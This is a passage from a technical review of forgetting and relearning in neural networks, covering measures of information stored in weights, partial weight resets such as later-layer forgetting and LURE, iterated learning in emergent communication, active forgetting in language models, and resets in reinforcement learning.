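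Another approach is to add noise. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) treats noise in the weights as an adjustable limit on information. With no noise, the weights could in principle hold the full dataset, and with enough of it they hold nothing. Achille and colleagues use noise in this way in their measure for a single dataset. They choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards, so that Q minimises

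average training loss under Q + β D(Q‖P)

The information in the weights is D(Q‖P) at this minimum, and β sets how much extra loss is acceptable in exchange for less information. In an example with one weight, P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a normal distribution with the same mean. If Q needs a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight holds about 5.9 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.1 is precise enough, it holds about 2.6 bits, and if Q can equal P, it holds none.

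Ordinary mutual information, which averages over all possible datasets, is a special case of this measure. If P and Q are both normal distributions, the measure depends on Fisher information, which describes how sharply a network's predictions change with small changes in its weights. The Fisher version is easier to compute for a large network, but it overestimated the mutual information by orders of magnitude in a one-dimensional test. A different P can change which of two networks counts as holding more information, so the choice of distributions matters more than the choice of a unit of measurement, to which Achille and colleagues compare it.

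### Counting memorised bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure information by compression, which requires only one model and one dataset. If a model gives a piece of text probability p, a standard coding method can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits. The number of memorised bits is how many this saves compared with storing the text without the trained model. To exclude general ability, they also subtract whatever a reference model could have saved. For example, a model that outputs all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ might have calculated them rather than memorised them.

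They first trained small language models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter (parameters are a network's weights and other adjustable numbers). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no retrievable data.

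Later work suggests that no single number of bits per parameter applies to all models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 for language models, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same method with random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. It describes its measurements as amounts the models stored, not as upper limits. The amount stored also depends on training time. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), earlier experiments reached 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. For adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to an existing model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small base model.

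The share of weights that a reset overwrites is a poor guide to the share of information it removes. Each of the 1,020 flower images is labeled as one of 102 species, so the labels contain about 6,800 bits in total. Even at the lowest of the capacity figures above, 0.78 bits per parameter, fewer than 9,000 parameters could store them all. Zhou and colleagues' standard reset on the flower data overwrites 75% of a network with millions of parameters, so the remaining quarter has far more room than the labels need. Image classifiers may have a different capacity from language models, but it would have to be hundreds of times smaller to change this conclusion. Capacity is only an upper limit, however, so this doesn't show how much information the spared layers actually hold.

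Like accuracy, compression counts can miss information that a model holds in another form. An inverted classifier gives the correct labels very low probabilities, so a count of memorised bits based on those probabilities is zero. In principle, the shortest description of the data would include a brief instruction to invert the answers and would recover everything. Morris and colleagues define memorisation by this shortest description, but no program can compute it in general, so they approximate it using the model's probabilities.

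### Information that a given observer can use

Whether the inverted answers count as information depends on what the person reading them can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this dependence explicit. Its motivating example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans, which has high mutual information with the plans but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. The theory restricts the observer to a set V of prediction methods. The usable information that X provides about Y is

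I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

With balanced classes, the inverted two-class classifier provides no usable information to an observer who must always give its answer a probability of at least one half. That observer can do no better than assign one half to each class. If V also includes methods that give the network's answer a lower probability, down to zero, the network provides one bit per label. Similarly, a last-layer reset leaves little usable information for an observer who sees only the final answers, but it may leave almost all of it for one who can fit a new output layer to the earlier layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*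 (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a representation can hold a lot of information about a label in a form so complicated that a simple predictor gets little from it.

Morris and colleagues studied language models trained on real text and found that, in some cases, prompting a model with the start of a training passage never produced the rest. Yet a test based on how well the model predicted each passage could identify the training passages with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

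Usable information can also increase without any new data. Inverting the answers a second time raises it from zero to one bit per label for the first observer. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A version of condition (ii) based on usable information would therefore behave differently from the original, because even a reset that uses no data could increase the information a limited observer can use from the network.

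*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) draws a further distinction between structure in data that an observer with limited computing time can detect, which it calls epiplexity, and information that looks random to that observer. Uniformly random labels have almost no epiplexity, however many bits they contain. The distinction matters for forget-and-relearn, which is meant to remove memorised detail and preserve general patterns, but mutual information does not capture it.

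The right observer depends on the purpose. In forget-and-relearn, the observer is the training procedure that continues from the altered weights, so information that this procedure cannot use has little value. In machine unlearning, it is an attacker whose methods nobody knows in advance. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* therefore applies its standard to the weights themselves and not only to the model's answers. If the altered weights have the same distribution as the weights of a model that never used the forget set, then anything an attacker could compute from them also has the same distribution for both models. Passing a test against one limited observer does not give this protection against a more capable one.

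## What partial resets remove first

Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis about relearning depends on which information a reset removes, as well as how much. For image classifiers, they use memorised examples as a stand-in for undesirable information. In their experiments, partial resets harmed performance on memorised and difficult examples more than on ordinary ones. But resets become less selective as they do more damage, and they also tend to make networks forget rare but valid examples.

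### Masks and actions

Zhou and colleagues describe a partial reset with a mask and two actions. The mask m assigns a 1 or a 0 to every weight in the network. Action s₁ supplies new values for the weights marked 1, and action s₀ does so for those marked 0. If Θ is the list of all weights and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the update is

Θ ← m(Θ) ⊙ s₁(Θ) + (1 − m(Θ)) ⊙ s₀(Θ)

The vocabulary comes from Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, an earlier paper with the same first author. An action can leave a weight alone, reinitialise it (draw a new random value), set it to zero or rewind it to its value before training. For example, suppose that four weights started at 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, and that training moved them to 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.7:

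| Reset | Mask | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reinitialise a random half | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, random, 0.4, random |
| Zero the smallest half and rewind the rest | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, 0, −0.5 |

The second reset keeps none of the trained values, so any information it preserves from training is in the choice of which weights to zero. It also needs a stored copy of the initial weights, which is not an input to the operation f in the formal definition.

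Knowledge evolution uses the first kind of reset, with the same mask in every round. In *Knowledge Evolution in Neural Networks*, Taha, Shrivastava and Davis (2021) decide before training which weights to keep. The mask can mark individual weights at random. In a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image, it can instead mark a block of filters that forms a smaller working network. Zhou and colleagues mostly tested the block version on ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They kept 80% of the filters in each layer and 80% of the connections within each of those, which preserves about 64% of the weights in most layers and reinitialises the rest.

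Iterative magnitude pruning uses the second kind, and the zeroed weights stay at zero. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) removed 20% of the surviving weights in each round, leaving about 51% after three rounds and 21% after seven. The mask passes at most one bit per weight from one round to the next, yet *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* applied such a mask to an untrained network and raised its accuracy on MNIST from about 10% to nearly 40%. A mask that kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to 80%. The paper's explanation is that training was already moving many of the pruned weights towards zero, so setting them to zero has part of the same effect as training.

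*RIFLE* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) resets only the final layer of a pretrained network. Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that the final layer usually fits the new data quickly, which leaves only small errors and therefore small corrections to the earlier layers. Resetting the final layer to random weights brings the errors back, so the earlier layers change more. On this account, the reset could help regardless of which information it destroys.

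In later-layer forgetting (LLF), the mask is 1 for layers before a threshold L, which are kept, and 0 for the rest, which are reset. Zhou and colleagues based this on Robert Baldock and colleagues' work on prediction depth. At each layer, a simple probe classifies an image by finding the training images with the most similar activations. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which the probe's answer always matches the network's final answer. Hard images tend to have greater prediction depth, so Zhou and colleagues expected resetting the later layers to remove mostly information about hard images.

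### Forgetting by brief imitation

A forgetting step can also replace all the weights and pass on information in another way. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trained two networks, a speaker and a listener, to play a game. The speaker sees an object with two attributes, such as colour and shape, and sends a short message that the listener must use to pick out the object. The networks develop their own language. Ideally it is compositional, meaning each symbol consistently stands for one attribute value. A listener that has learned the messages for a blue box and a red circle could then understand the message for a blue circle.

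At the start of each generation, both networks receive new random weights. The new speaker trains briefly on a record of the old speaker's messages, the new listener practises with the new speaker, and the two then play the game. In the original form of iterated learning, each learner sees only part of the previous generation's language. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) points out that most deep-learning versions instead limit how much the learner can extract from the examples, a limit called the learning bottleneck. Since the new speaker sees only messages, the outcome depends on the function the old speaker computed, not on its particular weights. In this respect, imitation fits the formal definition better than a weight reset does.

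Ren and colleagues measured compositionality by topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A perfectly compositional language scores 1. They found that networks learn compositional languages faster. When a new speaker imitated a less compositional language, its own messages were at first more compositional than those it was copying, and later came to match them. The length of the imitation phase therefore affected the language that the networks used after many generations:

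| Rounds of imitation per generation | Topographic similarity, generations 71–80 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.84 |

With too little imitation, almost nothing carries over, and with too much, the new speaker also copies the irregularities. This is a measured example of the "Goldilocks zone" that Zhou and colleagues propose. It is less clear that imitation itself is selective. Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, found that supervised imitation, which Ren and colleagues' speaker uses, tends to produce more average languages. In their experiments, imitation by reinforcement learning favoured compositional languages. Zhou and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement in Ren and colleagues' game to the play that follows imitation.

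### Easy and hard examples

Zhou and colleagues tested what a weight reset removes by copying a network at every training step and resetting part of the copy, while the original kept training without resets. They then compared the two networks' training accuracy on two groups of examples. Their first experiment used a small network trained on MNIST and two kinds of reset, one modeled on knowledge evolution, with a random mask, and the other on iterative magnitude pruning.

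One version of the test compared easy and hard images. An image counted as hard if its output margin, the highest class score minus the second highest, was among the smallest 10% in its batch. In the other version, the researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels and compared them with the correctly labelled ones. Both resets reduced accuracy more on the hard and randomly labelled images than on the others, even at stages of training when the undisturbed network classified both groups perfectly.

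The result for random labels is the more informative of the two. Almost any disturbance will affect small-margin images first, because a small change in their scores can change the answer. Suppose a reset added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every margin. An image with a margin of 8 would change class about 3 times in 100,000, and one with a margin of 1 would change class 31% of the time. We could not tell from this gap between easy and hard images which features the reset destroyed. The random labels do not have this problem, because the researchers chose them before training and no general feature of handwritten digits predicts them. When a reset damages those answers most, it is removing memorised associations first, whatever the mechanism.

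Resets with a random mask gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where Zhou and colleagues reinitialised half the weights of a four-layer convolutional network and of a ResNet18. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a fully trained ResNet50 and kept only the training images that it classified correctly. Both groups therefore started at 100%. The researchers did not have this network's initial weights, so they replaced the pruning-style reset with simply zeroing the smallest weights:

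| Reset | Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on hard images | Hard images as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinitialise a random 20% | 45.6% | 17.9% | 14% |
| Zero the smallest 50% | 89.8% | 47.3% | 36% |
| Zero the smallest 40% | 97.9% | 65.5% | 65% |
| Zero the smallest 30% | 99.7% | 80.1% | 88% |
| Zero the smallest 20% | 100% | 90.3% | Over 95% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies and the hard images' 10% share of the total, so a reset that affected all images equally would give 10%. Zeroing the smallest fifth of the weights caused errors almost exclusively on hard images. Reinitialising a random fifth still affected hard images at a higher rate than easy ones (82% against 54%), but about six in seven of the images it lost were easy. "Hard examples go first" therefore describes a mild reset well, but not a severe one. The two kinds of reset differ both in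 which weights they change and in whether they zero or reinitialise them, so the comparison does not show which difference matters more.

Zhou and colleagues define hard examples in their main text as those with the smallest output margin, but in the caption of their ImageNet table as those with the largest. The caption is probably a mistake, because a large margin makes an answer more difficult to change, and the images labelled hard lost more accuracy in every row.

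### Two codes for 32 objects

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on language. They trained a speaker to use two-letter messages to name 32 objects, which combined four shapes with eight colours. Half of the objects had names from a compositional code, in which the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape. In this code, a blue circle is "lc" and a blue square is "ls". The other half had names from a permuted code, which assigns the same 32 messages to objects at random. In the permuted code, a blue circle is "gc" and a blue square is "la".

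The researchers again reset part of a copy during training, choosing the weights either at random or by their initial size and either reinitialising them or setting them to zero. All four combinations damaged the permuted half more than the compositional half. This test defines undesirable information directly, since a permuted code cannot help anyone name a new combination of shape and colour. The permuted code is also harder to store because every name has to be learned separately, whereas in the compositional half each colour's letter recurs in two objects on average and each shape's letter in four. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the resets removed information because it was unhelpful or because little else in the data supported it.

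### Resets outside the accuracy band

Some resets either leave training accuracy almost unchanged or lower it to about chance, which makes selective forgetting difficult to measure. In knowledge evolution, resets barely change training accuracy on the flower data after the first two rounds, and the fixed mask is a likely reason. Taha and colleagues found that the kept weights grow over successive rounds while the reset ones shrink during training, and that the kept part performs increasingly well by itself. Once a network has learned to work without certain weights, reinitialising them again has little effect on its accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, training accuracy did fall during the first few passes through the data in each later round, but the new training caused this drop, not the reset. They attribute it to difficulties with optimisation.

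Zhou and colleagues tested iterative magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10 with two networks. Rewinding the surviving weights to their initial values left both networks close to chance, with only a small difference between easy and hard images. When they rewound the weights to their values after three passes through the data, accuracy recovered for both groups of images, but much more for the easy ones. A similar gap appeared between true and random labels.

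The first version may still hold information from training even when its accuracy is near chance, because the mask depends on the training data. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) report evidence that pruned networks retrain to the same regions of weight space as before. They conclude that the pruned networks could not have been found without first training the full network. They also show that large networks can be rewound to their initial weights if the training method is stable enough, so a later rewinding point is not always necessary.

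The easy/hard test cannot show whether LLF affects hard examples more than easy ones, because LLF resets the output layer, which reduces expected accuracy to 1/K for both. The argument that LLF targets hard examples relies instead on prediction depth.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt that memorised labels are stored mainly in a network's final layers. They trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, then rewound one layer at a time to an earlier stage of training. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the network's accuracy on the wrong labels. In a second experiment, they returned a single layer to its initial weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all of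 the wrong labels, so the information needed to produce them must have been in the other layers.

These experiments show that prediction depth, the first layer at which a simple probe can read the answer, is a weak guide to which layer holds the information behind that answer. They do not rule out LLF's rationale, because LLF resets several layers together. If two late layers held the same information, resetting only one would leave it in the network, but resetting both would remove it.

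### Rare examples and undesirable information

A recent theory suggests why resets might remove memorised examples first without any tendency to remove bad information. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, model training as a contest between repeated reinforcement and constant decay. In the simplest case, each pattern in the data has its own strength w, which changes at every step by

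w ← (1 − d)[w + ηx(θ − w)]

Here x is 1 if the pattern appears at that step and 0 if it does not, θ is its fully learned strength, η is the learning rate and d is the fraction lost per step. If the pattern appears with probability p, its average strength settles at the following share of θ:

(1 − d)ηp / [d + (1 − d)ηp]

With η = 0.2 and d = 0.001, a pattern that appears in one step out of 20 keeps 91% of its full strength, and one that appears in one step out of 2,000 keeps 9%. When patterns share weights, a rare pattern can still survive if common ones reinforce the same features, as they do for the compositional names but not for the permuted names.

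Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that learned 512 pairs of inputs and labels while weight decay slightly shrank all its weights at each step. At one rate of decay, the network retained 1% of the rarest pairs in a chosen group, but 82% when that group was shown about 3.4 times as often. Moving the extra repetitions from the start of training to the end, with the same examples in total, helped the network retain the chosen pairs but made it lose many of the others. The formula's ratio of reinforcement to decay predicted the network's answers less accurately than the decay rate alone. The theory describes gradual decay during training, so applying it to a sudden reset is an extrapolation.

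Gao and colleagues stress that survival in their model depends on support, not on truth or usefulness. If the same holds for resets, random labels disappear easily because nothing else in the data reinforces them, while a systematic mistake would be much more likely to survive. If every photograph of one flower species were labelled with the name of another, the wrong name would have as much support as a correct one, and far more than the correct label on a photograph of an unusual specimen.

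Zhou and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They use hard examples only as a proxy for complex and brittle information, and cite work by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang showing that memorising rare examples often improves generalisation. They answer that the network can learn those examples again in the relearning stage. But that stage also presents any mislabelled examples again, so the benefit must come from how the network relearns them, not from their removal.

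An experiment by Maini and colleagues gives an idea of how much valid information can go with the bad. During training, they assigned each example a few neurons that were active only when the network saw that example, and they later switched all of these neurons off. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the results were as follows:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
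| Other training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network forgot about 4,800 of the 5,000 deliberately mislabelled training images, but also about 4,100 of the 45,000 that had kept their original labels. Maini and colleagues found that most of those 4,100 were either unusual images that a network has to memorise, or images that were ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Test accuracy still rose, but forgetting thousands of wrong labels may have helped. With clean data, the loss of unusual images might outweigh the benefit.

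Language models show a similar trade-off. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature components of the weights, along which changes have little effect on the loss. The edited models recited much less memorised text but kept their general logical reasoning. They also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, although they could still find facts in a text they were given. Merullo and colleagues attribute these losses to narrowly used structures in the weights, which the models need for some useful abilities as well as for reciting training data.

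## What relearning does with the information that was kept

The forget-and-relearn hypothesis concerns what happens after a forgetting step. Zhou and colleagues propose that retraining amplifies surviving features that stay useful under the different conditions each step creates. Together with their results on what resets remove, the argument amounts to three claims:

1. Some useful features survive the step.
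2. Retraining under varied conditions strengthens these features.
3. Most of what the step destroys was unhelpful.

A network could also improve after a series of resets because it trained for longer, so a test of the hypothesis needs a second network that trains for just as long without resets.

### Resets compared with longer training

Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on five small image datasets. They used a ResNet18 and label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. One generation of training was 200 passes through the data. Some networks then trained for ten more generations, either straight through or with a reset before each one. The table gives their accuracy on test images:

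| Dataset (training images) | One generation | Ten more, no resets | Ten more, knowledge evolution | Ten more, LLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (1,020) | 51.0% | 66.9% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Birds (5,994) | 58.9% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft (3,334) | 57.2% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| Indoor scenes (5,360) | 56.0% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| Dogs (12,000) | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 68.5% |

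On the flower dataset, LLF gained about 20 percentage points over a single generation. Longer training alone would have given 16 of these, and the resets added the other 4. LLF also beat the equally long baseline on all five datasets after three extra generations, with a second loss function, and with a different network, DenseNet169. LLF has one setting that the baseline lacks, the depth at which the reset begins. The researchers tuned it, but they used the same depth for nearly all the ResNet18 experiments.

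Knowledge evolution did worse than training without resets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its fixed mask, which soon stopped causing any forgetting on the flower data. But with their second loss function, which encourages similar predictions for images of the same class, knowledge evolution beat the long baseline on three of the five datasets after ten extra generations, including by 4 points on aircraft. It still lost on the flower data.

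Results on larger datasets were also mixed. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, a ResNet50 scored 54.4% after one generation. Ten more generations lowered its accuracy to 49.3% without resets and raised it to 56.9% with LLF. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LLF did not improve on the long baseline. After three extra generations, a wide ResNet scored 95.9% with LLF against 96.3% without it on CIFAR-10, and 80.95% against 81.29% on CIFAR-100. The number of images per class cannot fully explain why LLF helped on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-100 also has 500.

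### Resets alongside other safeguards against overfitting

In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers. They tested two kinds of reset and gave each method the same number of weight updates. Shrink and perturb, a method by Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams, multiplies every weight by 0.4 and adds 0.1 times a new random initial value. In layer-wise reinitialisation, the first reset keeps only the earliest block of layers, and each later reset keeps one more block.

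The researchers combined these resets with three common techniques. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored ones. A learning-rate schedule makes the weight updates smaller as training proceeds, and weight decay keeps the weights small. A ResNet18 reached the following test accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Other techniques in use | No resets | Layer-wise | Shrink and perturb |
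|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| Augmentation | 70.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Augmentation and schedule | 71.2% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| All three | 77.9% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With all three techniques in place, adding more resets steadily lowered test accuracy. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that LLF brought no improvement on CIFAR, where they started from highly competitive training recipes. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that shrink and perturb overlaps with weight decay, because both leave the network with smaller weights. If so, part of the method's benefit has little to do with which information it destroys. Resets still made the results less sensitive to poor settings. At one learning rate without weight decay, ordinary training fell to 67.6% accuracy, while shrink and perturb stayed above 73% at every setting.

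Resets did help alongside all three techniques when Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 20% or 40% of the training images. On Tiny-ImageNet with 40% random labels, the best variant, which also trained each stage to imitate the previous stage's predictions, gained more than 15 points. Stopping ordinary training earlier did not close the gap. The researchers suggest that networks learn wrong labels late in training, so regular resets interrupt that learning.

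This is good independent evidence for the third claim. Resets help most when the data contain a lot of unhelpful information, and they barely help on clean data when other techniques already limit memorisation.

### Which layers improve

LLF could help in two ways. The late layers might improve because, after each reset, they learn from early layers that are already well developed. Or the early layers might improve because they have to work with a new set of late layers in each generation. Zhou and colleagues tested both explanations on the flower data by freezing some layers, which means that training no longer changes them:

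| Early layers | Late layers | Effect of further generations |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first generation | Reset and retrained each time | No significant gain |
| Keep training | New random values each time, then frozen | Significant gain |
| Keep training | The same random values each time, frozen | Much smaller gain |

In the last two set-ups, the output layer could still learn. The first result counts against the idea that the late layers benefit from a fresh start. The second result shows that the early layers can improve even when the layers after them contain only random numbers. Together, these results support the second claim.

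Zhou and colleagues take the third result as evidence that varied conditions matter. But this set-up also removes most of the forgetting, because once the late layers have their fixed random values, later resets leave them unchanged. Alternating between two fixed sets of random layers would separate the effect of variety from that of forgetting, because each reset would still disrupt the network but with little variety.

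In another experiment, the researchers reversed LLF by resetting early layers and keeping late ones. Test accuracy was lower than with LLF or the long baseline, although the reversed versions reset only 6% or 25% of the weights and LLF reset 75%. The researchers infer that the early layers held the more desirable information. Another possible explanation is that the late layers had learned to process features that no longer existed. Either way, the location of a reset matters more than the share of weights it overwrites. The layer-wise method, which begins by resetting nearly everything, also supports this conclusion, since with label smoothing it did worse than LLF on all five datasets after eight extra generations.

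After LLF, a simple probe could classify almost all the flower training images from the activations at the sixth layer, an earlier layer than in the networks trained with the other methods. This suggests that the network had relearned many hard examples using early-layer features, which are usually simpler and more general.

### Resetting two agents that share a language

The hypothesis also leads to predictions about networks that develop a language together. Fushan Li and Michael Bowling studied a game like the one Ren and colleagues used, with a speaker and a listener. When they periodically replaced the listener with an untrained one, the speaker's language became more compositional. They reasoned that compositional languages are easier to teach, so a speaker repeatedly paired with new listeners will come to favour such languages.

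Zhou and colleagues instead treat replacing the receiver as lopsided forgetting, because the receiver loses everything while the sender, which controls the messages, loses nothing. They therefore reinitialised 90% of the weights in both agents and kept the 10% whose initial values had been largest. This partial, balanced forgetting produced a clearly more compositional language than resetting only the receiver or resetting neither agent.

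The result shows that the receiver does not need a complete reset, but it does not rule out the teaching explanation. A receiver with 90% new weights has almost everything to learn, so a language that is easy to teach would still have an advantage. Resetting only the sender would be a more direct test.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked which symbol the sender used for each colour and shape. The consistent pairings survived from one generation to the next and grew more probable, while the irregular ones kept changing and weakened. The first two claims predict this pattern, which is more direct evidence for them than an improvement in the final score.

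### Choosing which weights to keep

LLF resets weights according to their depth alone, whereas LURE, the method by Ramkumar and colleagues, uses the data to select individual weights. After training on one large batch of data, LURE estimates how much the loss depends on each weight, keeps the most important 80% and reinitialises the rest before the next batch arrives.

The estimate comes from an earlier pruning method called SNIP. For a weight θ, it is proportional to

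|θ × ∂L/∂θ|

where L is the loss on a sample of the current batch. This is the rate at which the loss would change if one began to scale the weight down towards zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.2 scores only 0.002. The second weight is therefore the better candidate for a reset, despite its larger gradient.

Ramkumar and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into eight batches and a subset of ImageNet into three. Each network could also train again on all earlier batches. A ResNet18 had the following test accuracies at the end:

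| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, no resets | 89.5% | 63.0% | 81.4% |
| Training from scratch at each batch | 92.2% | 64.5% | 82.9% |
| LLF | 91.4% | 67.0% | 82.1% |
| LURE | 93.3% | 69.6% | 85.5% |

When training could not reuse earlier batches, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 35.5% for training from scratch, 48.8% for continued training and 55.4% for LURE. Keeping some of the earlier weights clearly helped in that setting.

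Whether LURE works by removing harmful information is less clear. After the first CIFAR-10 batch, deleting the 20% of weights that LURE would reset lowered training accuracy from 75.5% to 74.0% and test accuracy by only 0.3 points. Ramkumar and colleagues conclude that these weights were largely redundant, and that resetting them helps by freeing capacity for new data. On this account, the small amount of forgetting is almost incidental to the benefit.

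The size of the benefit may also depend on the rest of the training procedure. Zaidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with data arriving in five batches. Without other safeguards against overfitting, continued training did much worse than training from scratch, and shrink and perturb beat both. With carefully tuned safeguards, all three performed about equally. LURE's experiments used augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, but with the same settings for every dataset.

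### Active forgetting in language models

Resets can also prepare a network for a new task. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on English text. Every 1,000 updates, they reinitialised its embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. They did not reset the other layers, called the body.

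To adapt the model to another language, they froze the body and trained a new embedding layer on 5 million tokens of that language. Separately, they trained the body on an English task, then joined the two parts. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%:

| Language | Ordinary pretraining | With active forgetting |
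|---|---|---|
| English | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Vietnamese | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| German | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| Arabic | 41.2% | 59.5% |
| Thai | 35.3% | 59.7% |
| Average of 14 languages other than English | 53.3% | 62.7% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a body that keeps meeting new embeddings cannot rely on shortcuts tied to one set. The same reasoning applies to the early layers in the freezing experiments, which had to work with changing late layers. However, Chen and colleagues reset the input end, and resets there harmed the flower classifier. Which part to reset seems to depend on which part will later need replacing. Performance in English also fell slightly, so these results do not show the improvement on the original task that Zhou and colleagues sought.

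In *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024) tested active forgetting on text-generating models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on 12 languages, adapted them to 14 more and then taught them to follow instructions in English. The models with active forgetting did better on six of seven multilingual benchmarks.

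Ordinary models improved on the 14 added languages but got worse at others. At the largest size, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on languages from neither group rose from 28.7 to 30.8 after adaptation. The adapted model with active forgetting scored 28.4. Aggarwal and colleagues trained on only 10 billion tokens and call for tests on larger models and more data.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

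In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, often storing its experiences in a replay buffer and training on them repeatedly. The network trains more on the earliest experiences, from when the agent still acted badly, because they stay in the buffer longest. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues named the resulting overfitting "primacy bias". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that one remedy is to reinitialise the last layers periodically while keeping the replay buffer.

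Other versions reset the whole network. The new weights contain no information about past training, so the operation fails condition (ii) of the definition. The agent instead relearns from experiences kept outside the network in the buffer, including those collected after it had improved. *AltNet* (2025) notes that such resets cause sharp temporary drops in performance.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested full resets on three simulated robots. They trained each agent for a million steps and reset all of its networks every 200,000 steps. Resets improved performance on the two harder tasks, but not on the easiest. The relative advantage of resetting grew with noise in the agent's observations, but not with noise in its actions. On one of the harder tasks, the advantage vanished at the highest level of observation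 noise. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward diverged, not because they gradually lost the ability to learn.

Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, used a gentler method borrowed from machine unlearning, which adds random noise to the weights. After every ten training updates, each weight receives noise in proportion to F^(−1/4), where F is the weight's Fisher information, roughly how sensitive the network's output is to that weight. A weight with 10,000 times the Fisher information of another receives a tenth as much noise. On a task with a simulated humanoid, their agents earned an average reward of 150, compared with 120 for periodic resets and 95 for ordinary training. On several simpler tasks, the methods performed about equally.

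Falzari and Sabatelli treat the current batch as data to retain and earlier experiences as data to forget. But they evaluate the method by reward, not by whether it removes the influence of those earlier experiences.

These gains may not require forgetting at all. An alternative explanation is that long training reduces a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data, and that resets restore it. According to *AltNet*, the precise cause of this loss is still unknown. *FIRE* (2026) describes a method called plasticity injection, which restores plasticity without changing any predictions at first. It freezes the old output head (the final part of the network) and adds two identical new ones, so that the output becomes

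old head + new trainable head − new frozen head

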